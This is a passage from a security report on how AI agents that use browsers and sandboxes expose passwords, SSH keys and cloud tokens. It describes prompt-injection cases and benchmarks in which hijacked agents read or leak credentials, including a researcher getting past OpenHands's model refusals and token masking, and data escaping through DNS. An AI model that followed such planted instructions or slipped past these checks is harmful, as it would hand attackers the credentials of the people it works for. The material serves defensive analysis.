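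Wang (2025), in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser*, describes a version of the same method for Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents. The user approves each login on their own device, which then sends the login through an encrypted channel to a copy of the 1Password extension in the hosted browser. Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents* adds that the password does not reach the model or Browserbase's logs. The hosted machine still receives each login the user approves, but the user's other passwords are not sent to it.

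A password manager designed for people may not protect stored passwords from a hijacked AI assistant. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) responds to an attack that Stav Cohen and the research team at Zenity reported. In the attack, an AI assistant reads planted text, for example in a calendar invitation, while the user's 1Password extension is unlocked. Without running any attacker code, the hijacked assistant might then go to 1Password's website, sign in automatically through the extension and view stored items as the user could.

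Hall and Sen correctly argue that the attack does not bypass any of 1Password's security controls, but those controls were designed on the assumption that whoever operates the unlocked extension is the user. The attack is still limited because the extension fills a login only on matching sites, cannot export the whole vault and does nothing while locked. 1Password has also added a setting that turns off the automatic sign-in. It now has an Agentic Mode, which starts when Claude takes control of the browser and limits Claude to the logins the user has approved for the task.

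### How agent products handle logins

The safest option is not to log in at all, which was the only way to use ChatGPT's cloud browser in July 2026. That month's version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the browser accepted no credentials, used no password manager and stopped if a site required a login. Attacker code in such a browser would find no logged-in session to read or use, so the second of the five premises would not hold.

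Atlas, OpenAI's browser with ChatGPT built in, offers a weaker form of logged-out browsing. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, an agent in logged-out mode does not use existing cookies and is not logged in to the user's accounts without specific approval. But Atlas runs on the user's own computer, so the cookies presumably remain in the browser's profile even when the agent doesn't use them.

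Atlas therefore depends more on the first premise, that attacker code is kept from running. OpenAI says that the Atlas agent cannot run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications. When Atlas came out in October 2025, Willison quoted a further limit, that the agent could not access saved passwords or autofill data. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* invited users to import their saved passwords, so the passwords were on the machine but the agent could not access them. The invoice agent could not rely on such limits, because it has a command line and needs to download invoices.

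OpenAI soon dropped its ban on logins in the cloud browser. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reported that the company added a sign-in form on August 25, 2026. OpenAI's examples of suitable tasks now include reconciling invoices and updating accounting software, which is almost exactly the wholesale firm's job.

When the cloud browser reaches a supported login page, ChatGPT pauses and asks the user to sign in. A separate model first checks the request for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into a form that sends them directly to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model cannot see these credentials and that ChatGPT does not store them. The user can also take control of the browser, for example when the agent gets stuck.

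This design leaves no stored password for attacker code to read, although the password still passes through the remote browser. However, OpenAI keeps the logged-in session for later tasks, and Notebookcheck points out that the remaining cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. The separate browser limits the damage because it has none of the cookies or saved passwords from the user's own computer. A thief could reach only the accounts that the user has signed in to there, and the user can clear those sessions site by site.

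Using a fresh browser profile for each task removes sessions left over from earlier tasks. The nearest option in Atlas is Incognito mode. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* states that the browser does not keep cookies or site data after an Incognito session ends. Attacker code could then reach only the accounts that the current task needs, because their cookies stay in memory until the task ends.

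A fresh profile also does little good on a machine that is already compromised. Chromium's developers give the same warning about Incognito mode. Ackerman and colleagues describe malware that waits for the user to log in to new accounts and then steals the cookies. If the firm deletes the browser profile every night but keeps the same virtual machine, a program that arrived with Monday's invoices could still be there for Tuesday's login, so the firm would have to replace the whole virtual machine.

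Other products keep the browser profile or use the user's existing one. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser with its own cookies, autofill and password management. When a task needs the user's existing logins, OpenAI offers an extension that works in the user's Chrome profile. Anthropic offers a similar choice between its built-in browser and an extension called Claude in Chrome.

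A separate profile keeps the user's other logins out of the agent's browser unless the user imports them. The extensions give the agent access to every account the user is signed in to. Neither arrangement stops attacker code from reading a session that the agent uses, so both rely mainly on approval prompts and safety checks to prevent hijacking. Anthropic strongly advises against using either of its options to manage financial accounts, which would probably rule out the wholesale firm's accounting service.

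Password-manager integrations leave no saved password in the agent's browser, but they work best when someone is available to approve each login. 1Password for Claude prompts for approval in every new session, and the invoice agent may start before anyone is at work. The firm could have an employee approve the accounting login once, then keep the browser profile until that login session expires. The agent could then work unattended again, but attacker code would have days or weeks to find the session cookie.

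## SSH keys, repository tokens and cloud credentials in files

The other two secrets in the invoice agent's virtual machine, the SSH key for the archive server and the cloud token for the backups, are stored in ordinary files. The command-line tools that copy the invoices read these files whenever they run, usually without asking for a password.

### Where the tools look

An SSH key pair consists of a private key, which stays with the person or program that logs in, and a public key, which the server uses to check signatures that only the private key can produce. OpenBSD's *ssh-keygen*, the manual for the program that creates the keys, lists a handful of standard file names for private keys, all in the .ssh folder in the user's home folder. According to OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the login program tries nearly the same names unless the user specifies another. A private key file doesn't record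 which servers accept it, but another file in the same folder lists servers the user has connected to, by default with readable names.

Git, the version-tracking program most developers use, can also save passwords and tokens for code repositories on services such as GitHub. Git's manual warns that one storage method keeps them on disk indefinitely and unencrypted, "protected only by filesystem permissions". The command-line tool for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, looks for credentials in what AWS describes as a plain text file in the user's home folder. Google Cloud's *Application Default Credentials* explains that a login command writes the user's credentials to a "well-known location" that depends only on the operating system.

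Fixed locations let a backup script work on any machine without special settings. They also mean attacker code doesn't have to search the whole disk.

Keys in project files are less predictable, because a programmer may put a database password in a settings file next to the code, under whatever name the project uses. Joshi separates secrets that a rule can find "by place", such as SSH keys and cloud logins, from those it can find only by name. Hiding a fixed login folder from an agent rarely disrupts its work, but a project's settings file may hold both a password and the values the program needs to start.

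According to *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), coding agents inherit whatever credentials are in the developer's environment. These often include a token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, which may let its holder publish new versions of the developer's software. The paper also cites a survey of public GitHub repositories that found 24,008 secrets in the configuration files of MCP servers, programs that connect agents to outside services. The survey shows that developers often write keys into these files, but only 2,117 of the secrets were valid, and files published by mistake are weak evidence about private sandboxes.

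Criminals have already used the fixed locations to steal credentials on a large scale. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool that developers use to build software. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm compromises* describes a script in these versions that ran automatically after installation on Linux and macOS and searched the machine for credentials. GitGuardian's *The Nx "s1ngularity" attack* reports 2,349 stolen credentials from 1,079 systems, including GitHub tokens, npm keys and SSH keys. More than 1,100 of the credentials were still valid. The attackers then used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

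The Nx victims were mostly developers working on their own computers, and the attackers did not need to trick a model. The theft is still good evidence for the second premise, that attacker code can read a secret once it runs. An agent that installed the same package in a sandbox would have run the same script, with access to any credentials there.

### Permissions protect against other accounts

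File permissions normally let only the owner read these files. On a shared server, this stops one user from taking another's SSH key. In the invoice agent's virtual machine, attacker code runs under the account that owns the key, so the kernel allows it to open the file, just as it allows the archiving tool to.

Docker's *Manage credentials* acknowledges this limit for Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in isolation on a developer's computer. Docker normally saves credentials in the host's password store. If the host doesn't have one, Docker saves them in a file that only the user's account can read, and warns that any process able to read the file can retrieve them. That file is on the host, where a sandboxed agent shouldn't be able to reach it, but the sandbox wouldn't protect the same kind of file stored inside it.

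An agent program can add its own rule that hides credential files from the commands it runs. Joshi found such rules hard to write because they describe a path, not the file. If a command can move a hidden key to another folder, it may be able to read the key there, so the rule must also block renaming the file or any folder above it. A rule based on names can miss a backup copy with a slightly different ending. Joshi set the standard of hiding the fixed login locations from every tool in every mode, but Joshi's own program, Crewroom, did not meet it.

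The firm could instead give the SSH key to a separate account and let the agent's account request only one operation, copying a finished invoice to the archive. An attacker's code could then add files to the archive but not read the key, provided it had no administrator rights. This takes more work than copying a key into a folder, including writing the program that handles the requests.

### What a passphrase adds

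When ssh-keygen creates a key, it asks for a passphrase to encrypt the private key file. A thief who copies the file must guess the passphrase. The encryption deliberately makes each guess slow, and the user can make it slower. OpenBSD recommends passphrases of 10 to 30 characters and warns against ordinary sentences, because English prose has only one or two bits of entropy (a measure of unpredictability) per character. By that estimate, a 20-character English phrase has 20 to 40 bits, or about a million to a trillion possibilities.

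The passphrase is optional, though, and nobody is there to type it when an agent starts work before anyone arrives. The wholesale firm could leave the passphrase empty, which removes the protection. It could save the passphrase in a script in the virtual machine, but attacker code could read the script as easily as the key. Or an employee could unlock the key after each restart and leave it unlocked.

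The third option normally uses ssh-agent, a program that holds unlocked private keys in memory and signs login requests with them. It predates AI agents and is unrelated to them. According to OpenBSD's *ssh-agent* manual, a key stays loaded "forever" unless the user sets a time limit. Other programs reach ssh-agent through a socket, a channel that they open much like a file. The manual says that only the current user can access the socket, but that it is "easily abused by root [the administrator account] or another instance of the same user".

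Once ssh-agent holds the unlocked key, attacker code can log in to the archive server without knowing the passphrase. The code can't get the private key from ssh-agent, which returns only signatures, although code with administrator rights could probably find the key in ssh-agent's memory. The passphrase still helps if someone copies the encrypted file to another computer or a backup of the virtual machine leaks, because the file is useless to anyone who can't guess the passphrase.

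### Forwarding signatures from the host

A developer can run ssh-agent on the host and let the sandbox send it requests, an arrangement called agent forwarding. Docker Sandboxes does this automatically if ssh-agent is already available on the host. A login from the sandbox then works as follows:

1. The user loads a private key into ssh-agent on the host and types the passphrase there, if the key has one.
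2. Docker connects ssh-agent to a socket in the sandbox and sets an environment variable that tells programs where to find it.
3. A program in the sandbox contacts a server, gets the list of available public keys from ssh-agent and offers one to the server.
4. The program sends ssh-agent a login request to sign, which includes an identifier for that particular connection.
5. On the host, ssh-agent signs the request with the private key and returns only the signature.
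6. The server checks the signature against the public key it has on file and lets the program in.

The private key never enters the sandbox, so even an administrator there can't copy it. A thief can't reuse a signature for a different connection, because each signature covers the identifier of the connection it was made for.

But attacker code in the sandbox can request signatures too. Bernat, in *Safer SSH agent forwarding*, warns that anyone who can communicate with ssh-agent can log in to remote servers as its user. Miller (2022), in *SSH agent restriction*, calls ssh-agent a "frequently-exploited target". Miller describes an attack in which a user forwards ssh-agent to a machine that an attacker controls, and the attacker uses the keys to log in elsewhere. An attacker who hijacks a sandbox is in much the same position.

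Forwarding limits how long the attacker can use the key, because access ends when the sandbox stops or the user removes the key from ssh-agent. Docker also applies the sandbox's network rules to SSH connections, so code that can request a signature may still be unable to reach the target server. However, an attacker who logs in once might add their own public key to the server and return later without the sandbox.

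Forwarding can also expose more than a key file would, because it normally makes every key in the developer's ssh-agent available to the sandbox. If the ssh-agent holds keys for test servers, production servers and a personal GitHub account, the sandbox can use all of them, even if the task needs only one. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee avoids this by running a separate ssh-agent for Docker Sandboxes, with a key that GitHub accepts only for signing code changes. If GitHub accepted the key for logins, the coding agent could access every repository that Lee's account can reach.

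OpenSSH, the standard SSH software, has offered a more precise limit since version 8.9 in 2022. The user can specify which servers a key may log in to and under which accounts, and ssh-agent refuses other requests. The firm could restrict its key to the archive server this way. Miller cautions that the feature needs recent software on most of the machines involved and doesn't work for signing code changes. It also restricts the destination more reliably than the route, because an attacker who controls one machine along the way can pass on requests from other machines.

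An older option requires the user to confirm each signature. Miller reports that few people use it and that an attacker can often get approval by waiting until the user expects a request. When Miller wrote, the confirmation window didn't show which server the login was for. The option wouldn't work for the invoice agent, because nobody would be there to approve the requests.

### The OpenHands token leak

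OpenHands, an AI coding agent made by All-Hands AI, kept a GitHub token in its container so it could work with the user's repositories. In 2025, Rehberger showed that text on a web page could make the agent send that token to an outside server. Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, which describes the attack, includes the request that carried the token to the server.

The model refused Rehberger's initial attempts to make it read the token and send it to a third party. OpenHands also hides the token's value whenever the software recognizes it in the agent's output. Rehberger got past both defenses and called the final method reliable, but did not give a success rate. The token left the container when the chat window loaded an image from Rehberger's server, without the user clicking anything.

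The vendor was slow to respond. Rehberger reported the flaw privately on March 13, 2025, and heard nothing after following up a week later. On March 30, Rehberger opened a public ticket complaining that nobody was assessing security reports, and someone replied that the company would look at this one. The company did not answer inquiries in June and July. Rehberger published on August 9, almost five months after the first report, and the company replied the same day. The suggested fix was to stop the chat window from loading images from untrusted sites, which would have blocked this way of leaking the token but left the token in the container.

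This is one researcher's demonstration against one product, but a secret did leave the sandbox, unlike in Rehberger's earlier demonstration with Claude. The account ends when the token reaches the server, so it does not show what the token could access. The model's refusals mattered only because Rehberger was working through the model, since an attacker's own code would not be subject to them.

### Secrets that nobody meant to leave there

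The GitHub token was in OpenHands's container on purpose, but other secrets get into a sandbox by accident, often while someone is setting it up.

The simplest way for SSH keys and cloud logins to end up in a sandbox is for someone to copy in a developer's home folder to bring over familiar settings, since both are normally stored there. Sharing the folder has the same effect without a copy. DZone warns that if a Docker Sandboxes user chooses the home folder as the agent's workspace, all of it becomes visible and writable in the sandbox.

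Container images can keep secrets that their developers thought they had deleted. An image is the template for starting containers, and it is made of layers that each record the changes from one build step. If a developer copies an SSH key into the image to download private code and deletes it in a later step, the key disappears from the finished container's files but remains in the earlier layer. Dash0's *How to Use SSH Keys Inside a Docker Container* warns that anyone who can download the image can extract the key. Attacker code in a running container normally can't see the deleted file, so this leak mainly helps people who can access the company's stored images. If the developer forgets to delete the key, every container started from the image has a readable copy.

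A virtual machine snapshot, which saves the machine's state so that it can be restored later, causes a similar problem. If the firm takes a snapshot after logging in to its cloud storage and every morning starts a new machine from it, each machine begins with the same credentials. Deleting them from one machine doesn't remove them from the snapshot. A snapshot that also saves memory may include any unlocked private keys that ssh-agent was holding.

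Setup scripts can leave tokens behind too. A script that needs a password only once, to download code, might store it using the Git method that keeps passwords indefinitely. Even a short-lived token is exposed while it is present. For example, OpenAI's Codex used short-lived GitHub tokens to copy repositories into its cloud containers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026). Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that Codex did not properly check the names of branches, which are separate lines of work within a repository. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could put commands in a branch name, run them inside the agent's container and retrieve the token.

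The Codex attack exploited a flaw in the software around the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw, and TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'* lists stricter input checks and new token controls among the changes. Codex deletes setup secrets before the agent starts work, but this can't protect a token while hostile commands are already running alongside it.

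A user can also leave a secret in the sandbox by logging in to an agent there. Docker's product keeps the login tokens of several well-known agents on the host, but it does not support this for third-party agents, even those that extend a built-in one. Docker warns that if the user logs in to a third-party agent inside the sandbox, the real token is stored there. Attacker code running in the sandbox could then find it.

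Docker warns that typing a secret in a command records it in the command history. The warning is about the host, but it applies equally to a developer who tests a cloud login inside a sandbox. Deleting the credentials file afterwards would not remove the copy in the history.

A cloud machine may also provide credentials that are not in any file. For example, code running on an AWS virtual machine with an assigned role can get temporary credentials for that role from Amazon's metadata service.

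### What the invoice agent's files open

How much an attacker gains from the invoice agent's SSH key depends on what the agent's account can do on the archive server. If it is an ordinary account that owns the archive folder, the attacker could alter or delete every stored invoice and read the suppliers' names, prices and bank details in them. If the account allows a full command line, the attacker could also run programs on the server and try to reach other machines on the firm's network, including some that the sandbox might not be able to reach directly. If an administrator used the same key for several servers, the attacker could log in to those too.

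The cloud token gives access to at least the backup storage. An attacker with read permission could download old copies of the invoices, including some the firm has since removed from the archive, and one with delete permission could destroy the backups. The worst case is a token created when an employee logged in once with their own cloud account to test the script. It might carry all of that employee's permissions, so an attacker could read unrelated company data or rent servers at the firm's expense.

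Keeping both secrets in one virtual machine also weakens the backup. The firm presumably pays for cloud storage to recover its files if the archive server fails or someone damages it. An attacker who can delete files in both places could destroy the originals and the backups at the same time, then demand payment for a copy.

If the attacker had copied the two files, deleting the virtual machine would not end their access. The archive server would accept the SSH key until someone removed its public half from the server. A long-term AWS credential has no expiry date, and AWS advises against using one. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about its service account keys, which belong to a program instead of a person, because a thief needs nothing else to use one. The firm would have to find out which credentials had been in the machine, including any that arrived by accident, and then revoke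 each one at the service that accepts it.

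## How often agents give up secrets in tests

An attacker can steal a secret by persuading the model to fetch it and send it out, or by getting the model to run a program that does this. In the first case, the model carries out each step itself, so it can still refuse when it reaches a password file or an unfamiliar address. But refusing cannot help once the model has started a program whose purpose it did not recognize.

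Most published tests measure how often a model gives up a secret when some text tells it to, not what happens after attacker code starts running. From then on, the outcome depends on what the code can read, as in the scripted runs of Li and colleagues' audit.

### When the user delivers the instruction

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the colleague's saved AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. The colleague ran it. Anthropic reports that when the team repeated the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out in 24 of 25 runs.

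Anthropic's defenses in the model look for departures from what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instruction, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The engineers say that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. They conclude that only limits outside the model would have worked, such as egress control or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach.

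The test ran one prompt 25 times, so the true rate for that prompt could be anywhere from about 80% to 99%. The exercise doesn't show how many employees would fall for such an email. It also applies less directly to an agent that runs a fixed task unattended, such as the invoice agent, since an attacker would have to trick whoever writes its instructions.

However, agents may soon encounter the same text without a user supplying it. When the researchers posted the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack workspace, someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The researchers then added a unique marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

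### Instructions planted in pages and files

Models are much better at resisting a plain command from a stranger. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) gave agents a command line and a project file containing secrets, then asked them to summarize a web page containing a hidden, fake user command to upload the file. They ran 100 attacks and counted one as successful only if the agent sent the file to a remote server. Attacks succeeded 0% to 2% of the time against most of the OpenAI models tested, but 26% of the time against the small open model gpt-oss-20b.

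Ye and colleagues then added text that imitated the model's own reasoning and justified the upload. The attack's success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model.

The researchers attribute this to models identifying who is speaking mainly by the style of the text, even when a label marks the text as part of a web page. When they reworded the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove the model's typical style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In a further 1,000 attempts to steal data, they measured how strongly the model's internal activity represented the planted text as coming from a trusted speaker. The attack succeeded 2% of the time where this measure was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

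If this is right, a model that refuses the plain command may only have learned that requests for secrets files are a common attack. It would then be more likely to fail when the request takes an unfamiliar form. The newest model in the experiment was GPT-5, so the exact rates are dated. The gap between two versions of the same request is more informative, because it shows that a near-zero rate on one version may not mean a low rate on the other.

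*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026), a broader test, gave 19 models 40 command-line jobs, such as fixing bugs and setting up software. The researchers planted instructions in files, file names and program output that the agent would encounter. Of their 56 attacks, 11 were designed to steal data, including environment variables, SSH keys and other credentials. The researchers wrote the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each model.

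Across 26,220 runs without added defenses, a judge model flagged the agent as influenced by the attack in 19.6% of runs, averaged across models. An automatic check for concrete evidence, such as a changed credential, put the average at 15.4%. The judge may have missed cases. In a sample that people also labeled, it missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised, though the researchers deliberately included many disputed runs in that sample.

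These averages include attacks that tried to corrupt a project or install bad software, and the judge counted a run as compromised even if the agent only partly followed the planted instruction, so the averages are not rates of secret theft.

One run shows how an agent can expose a credential during ordinary work. The user asked GPT-4o-mini to remove insecure cryptography from a project. Planted program output included a claim that a security audit had to come first. The model read the AWS credentials, copied them into a project file and then went back to the job. It did not send them anywhere, but anyone who later received that file would have had them.

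The user may see no sign of such an attack. GPT-5 finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, often treating the planted instruction as part of the task.

INFUSE also reports two encouraging results, but they provide little evidence about secrets because both drew on the same group of 20 attacks, none of which tried to steal data. Repeatedly telling the model to obey only the user's original instruction cut the attacks' average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a selection of especially vulnerable tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 102 worked again.

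### Screens, inboxes and attackers who adapt

The tests above used command-line agents. An older benchmark, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, June 2025), tested agents that also work through screenshots. Its 306 pages imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email inbox. About three-quarters of the attacks tried to obtain private information, often combined with another harmful action. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as computer-use agents on the 219 pages that required access to the whole computer.

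The inbox results are the most relevant to the invoice agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 44.9% of the inbox attacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 37.2%. On the imitation BBC site, where the attack appeared as a pop-up, the rates were 0% and 16.7% respectively. Both models are now far behind current ones, so these rates are only of historical interest. But the difference between sites suggests that a planted instruction works better where a request would normally appear.

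Cao and colleagues tested this idea with Gemini 2.5 Pro working as a browser agent. It attempted 96.7% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to emails, but only 16.7% when the user asked it just to summarize them. The invoice agent acts on the emails it reads, so its task is probably closer to replying.

In *Conartist*, published in November 2026, Rong, Lu and colleagues tested OpenClaw running four models on 576 attack cases. A single direct instruction to do harm failed in every case on every model. The researchers then used another model as the attacker. It planted false information that made the harmful action seem necessary for the user's task, then revised that information based on how the agent responded. Within three attempts, this attack succeeded in 32.1% of cases against Qwen3.5-Plus, 22.9% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21.4% against GPT-5.4 and 17.2% against Claude Haiku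 5.5.

The attack also worked on agents using a graphical interface, in a test of only 24 cases. It succeeded in 16 of them against Qwen3.5-Plus and in 4 against Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had an extra service scanning its screenshots for injections. The scanning also interfered with legitimate tasks, of which the Claude agent completed only 41.7%.

The cases covered 30 different goals, and some involved credentials. In one, planted data led the agent to investigate a suspicious payment record, and it read a table of API keys before recognizing the injection. In another, the agent dismissed a planted comment about recording credentials but still included a database password in its report.

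A real attacker would usually know less than the attacker in this experiment, which could study how the agent handled each task. When Rong and colleagues reused their strategies after changing the task's goal, the success rate fell to 3.65%. When they assigned tasks at random, it fell to 2.78%. An outsider writing to the wholesale firm would be somewhere in between. They couldn't watch the agent work, but they could guess that it reads invoices, enters them in an accounting service and stores copies.

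### Harm the model does not see

There is less evidence about actions whose purpose the model fails to recognize. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 desktop tasks in which the user's request is harmless and the danger appears only during the work. For example, a sign-in page may be a phishing site, or a document that the user wants forwarded may contain credentials. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused the harm in 73.0% of tasks. When the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious, the rate fell substantially.

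Claude 4.5 Sonnet submitted personal information to the phishing site in 75.0% of the 64 phishing tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 57.8%. Opening the page did not count as a failure. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run went wrong, so all these rates are higher than they would be for a single run.

The researchers also found that the models mostly refused in the first few steps and rarely reconsidered later. An attacker's program that arrives halfway through a long job may therefore get less scrutiny than a suspicious opening request. But only 32 of the 300 tasks involved malware, so the benchmark supports this concern only indirectly.

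### Why the rates differ

These tests differ in several ways at once, so comparing results within one test is safer than comparing results across tests.

The source of an instruction, or at least its apparent source, affects whether a model obeys it. Claude obeyed the pasted prompt almost every time, while the models Ye and colleagues tested usually ignored a stranger's command unless it resembled their own reasoning.

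Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker adapts them. In Rong and colleagues' test, handwritten multi-step attacks succeeded in 2.1% to 5.6% of cases, far below the adaptive attacker's rates on the same models. Human attackers can adapt too. Rehberger stole a token from OpenHands only after the model had refused earlier versions of the attack.

Results can differ several-fold between models. On INFUSE, attacks influenced Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9%. Newer or more capable models weren't always safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is misleading because many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

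The interface can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's safety documentation, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The graphical result is therefore more relevant to a firm choosing a model for a computer-use agent, even if the coding result is in the headline.

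Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Anthropic counted credentials sent to an outside server, while Rong and colleagues sometimes counted an unauthorized read. Cao and colleagues separated attempted attacks from completed ones. On their imitation Booking.com site, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 59.4% of the attacks and completed 36.7%. The measure that matters more depends on the secret, because an attacker may be able to use a logged-in session without sending it out.

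### From one attempt to many

Gray Swan, a security firm, runs benchmarks that measure how often prompt injection succeeds, though not specifically how often it exposes a secret. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in the firm's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeed about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts, the rate is around 5% to 6%.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

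1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the chance that at least one attempt works is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. Someone who sent the wholesale firm one malicious invoice on each of 250 working days would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chance of success on the next. That is unlikely to be exactly true. An attacker who learns from failures does better over time, while repeating a hopeless attack achieves nothing. Several published results allow a check:

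| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
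| Qwen3.5-Plus, Conartist | 15.6% | 3 | 40% | 32.1% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In every row, the measured rate is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, probably because the average combines cases with different success rates. Suppose an attack always works on one target in 100 and never on the other 99. A single attempt on a random target succeeds 1% of the time, and repeating it on the same target doesn't raise that rate. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger to one firm. Still, repeated attempts raised the success rate a great deal in each of these tests.

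An attacker can also try many firms once instead of trying one firm many times. At a success rate of 0.1%, malicious invoices sent to 10,000 similar agents would succeed against ten of them on average. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but it assumes that the invoices are as good as the benchmark's attacks, and most criminals' first efforts may well be worse.

### Whether better models solve the problem

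Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios.

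Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true rate as high as 2.3% could still plausibly produce it. Attackers, however, look for attacks the test left out rather than choosing at random.

Paying for a better model is reasonable given these figures, but it still matters where a firm keeps its keys. In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run attacker code in 60% to 80% of attempts, testing three variants five times each. A model that rejects nearly every instruction it identifies as hostile can still run an attacker's program that looks like a harmless part of its work.

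Better training does little against attacks that don't have to persuade the model, such as the Nx theft and the Codex branch-name flaw. An SSH key in the agent's home folder is also just as readable under Opus 5 as it was under the models of 2024. The acceptable chance of running attacker code depends on the secret. One success in a thousand attempts may be tolerable if a cloud token can only add files to a backup folder, but it is much harder to accept if the token carries an employee's full permissions, because every message the agent reads gives an attacker another chance to reach it.

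## How a secret gets out of the sandbox

Attacker code running in the sandbox can read every secret there, but a copied cloud token is useless to an attacker who never receives it. To keep the secrets from getting out, the sandbox would have to block every way out, and an agent that browses the web needs several of them open.

Secrets are also small. A limit on outgoing traffic might stop an attacker from taking ten years of invoices, but a typical password or API key is well under 200 characters, so even a very slow connection is enough.

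### What egress control can block

Isolation does not restrict the network by itself, as Tuttle (2026) points out in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, an article for the hosting company Vercel. In Vercel's own product, a new sandbox can reach the whole public internet unless the developer chooses a stricter policy, according to the company's *Sandbox firewall*.

Vercel's firewall runs on the host, where attacker code in the sandbox can't switch it off, and intercepts the sandbox's outgoing connections. A developer can set it to block everything, allow only approved destinations, or inspect individual requests.

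Blocking all outbound traffic is hard because of DNS, the system that translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A lookup may pass through several servers before it reaches the one responsible for that name, and an attacker who runs that server can receive data placed in the name. Hadad (2026), in *Cracks in the Bedrock*, used DNS to get data out of the isolated network mode of Amazon's AgentCore. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox* describes the same gap in Anthropic's product, where filters blocked web traffic but lookups happened before the filters could act. Vercel's strictest setting blocks lookups too, but if a developer approves numerical addresses and no names, the firewall lets the sandbox look up any name.

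A secret can leave even a fully disconnected sandbox in the results it returns. In the INFUSE tests, for example, a model copied AWS credentials into a project file. The GitHub token in OpenHands leaked through an image in the chat window, which a rule on the container's network might not have covered.

An agent that browses the web can't do its work without a network. As a compromise, Tuttle suggests letting the sandbox download what it needs, then cutting its connection before any untrusted code runs. This works for a coding agent that installs its tools and then writes a program, but not for the invoice agent, because the invoices that might carry an attack arrive over the network and the agent needs the network to process them.

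### Approved lists and inspecting proxies

An allowlist blocks every destination except those on it. Vercel's firewall usually enforces the list by reading the site name that a program sends, unencrypted, at the start of a secure connection. It doesn't decrypt the request that follows, so it can't see passwords or page contents, or check that the request is for the site named. Some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines, so a program could name an approved site and then request a different one. Vercel says many providers reject such requests, but its firewall doesn't prevent them by default.

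The invoice agent uses the same few services every morning, but its list of approved sites would still grow, because web pages commonly load scripts and images from other companies' servers and a login may pass through an identity provider. If a supplier sends a link to an invoice instead of attaching it, someone has to decide whether to approve the supplier's site, and the link could come from an attacker. An agent that compares prices across unfamiliar shops could hardly work with a list at all.

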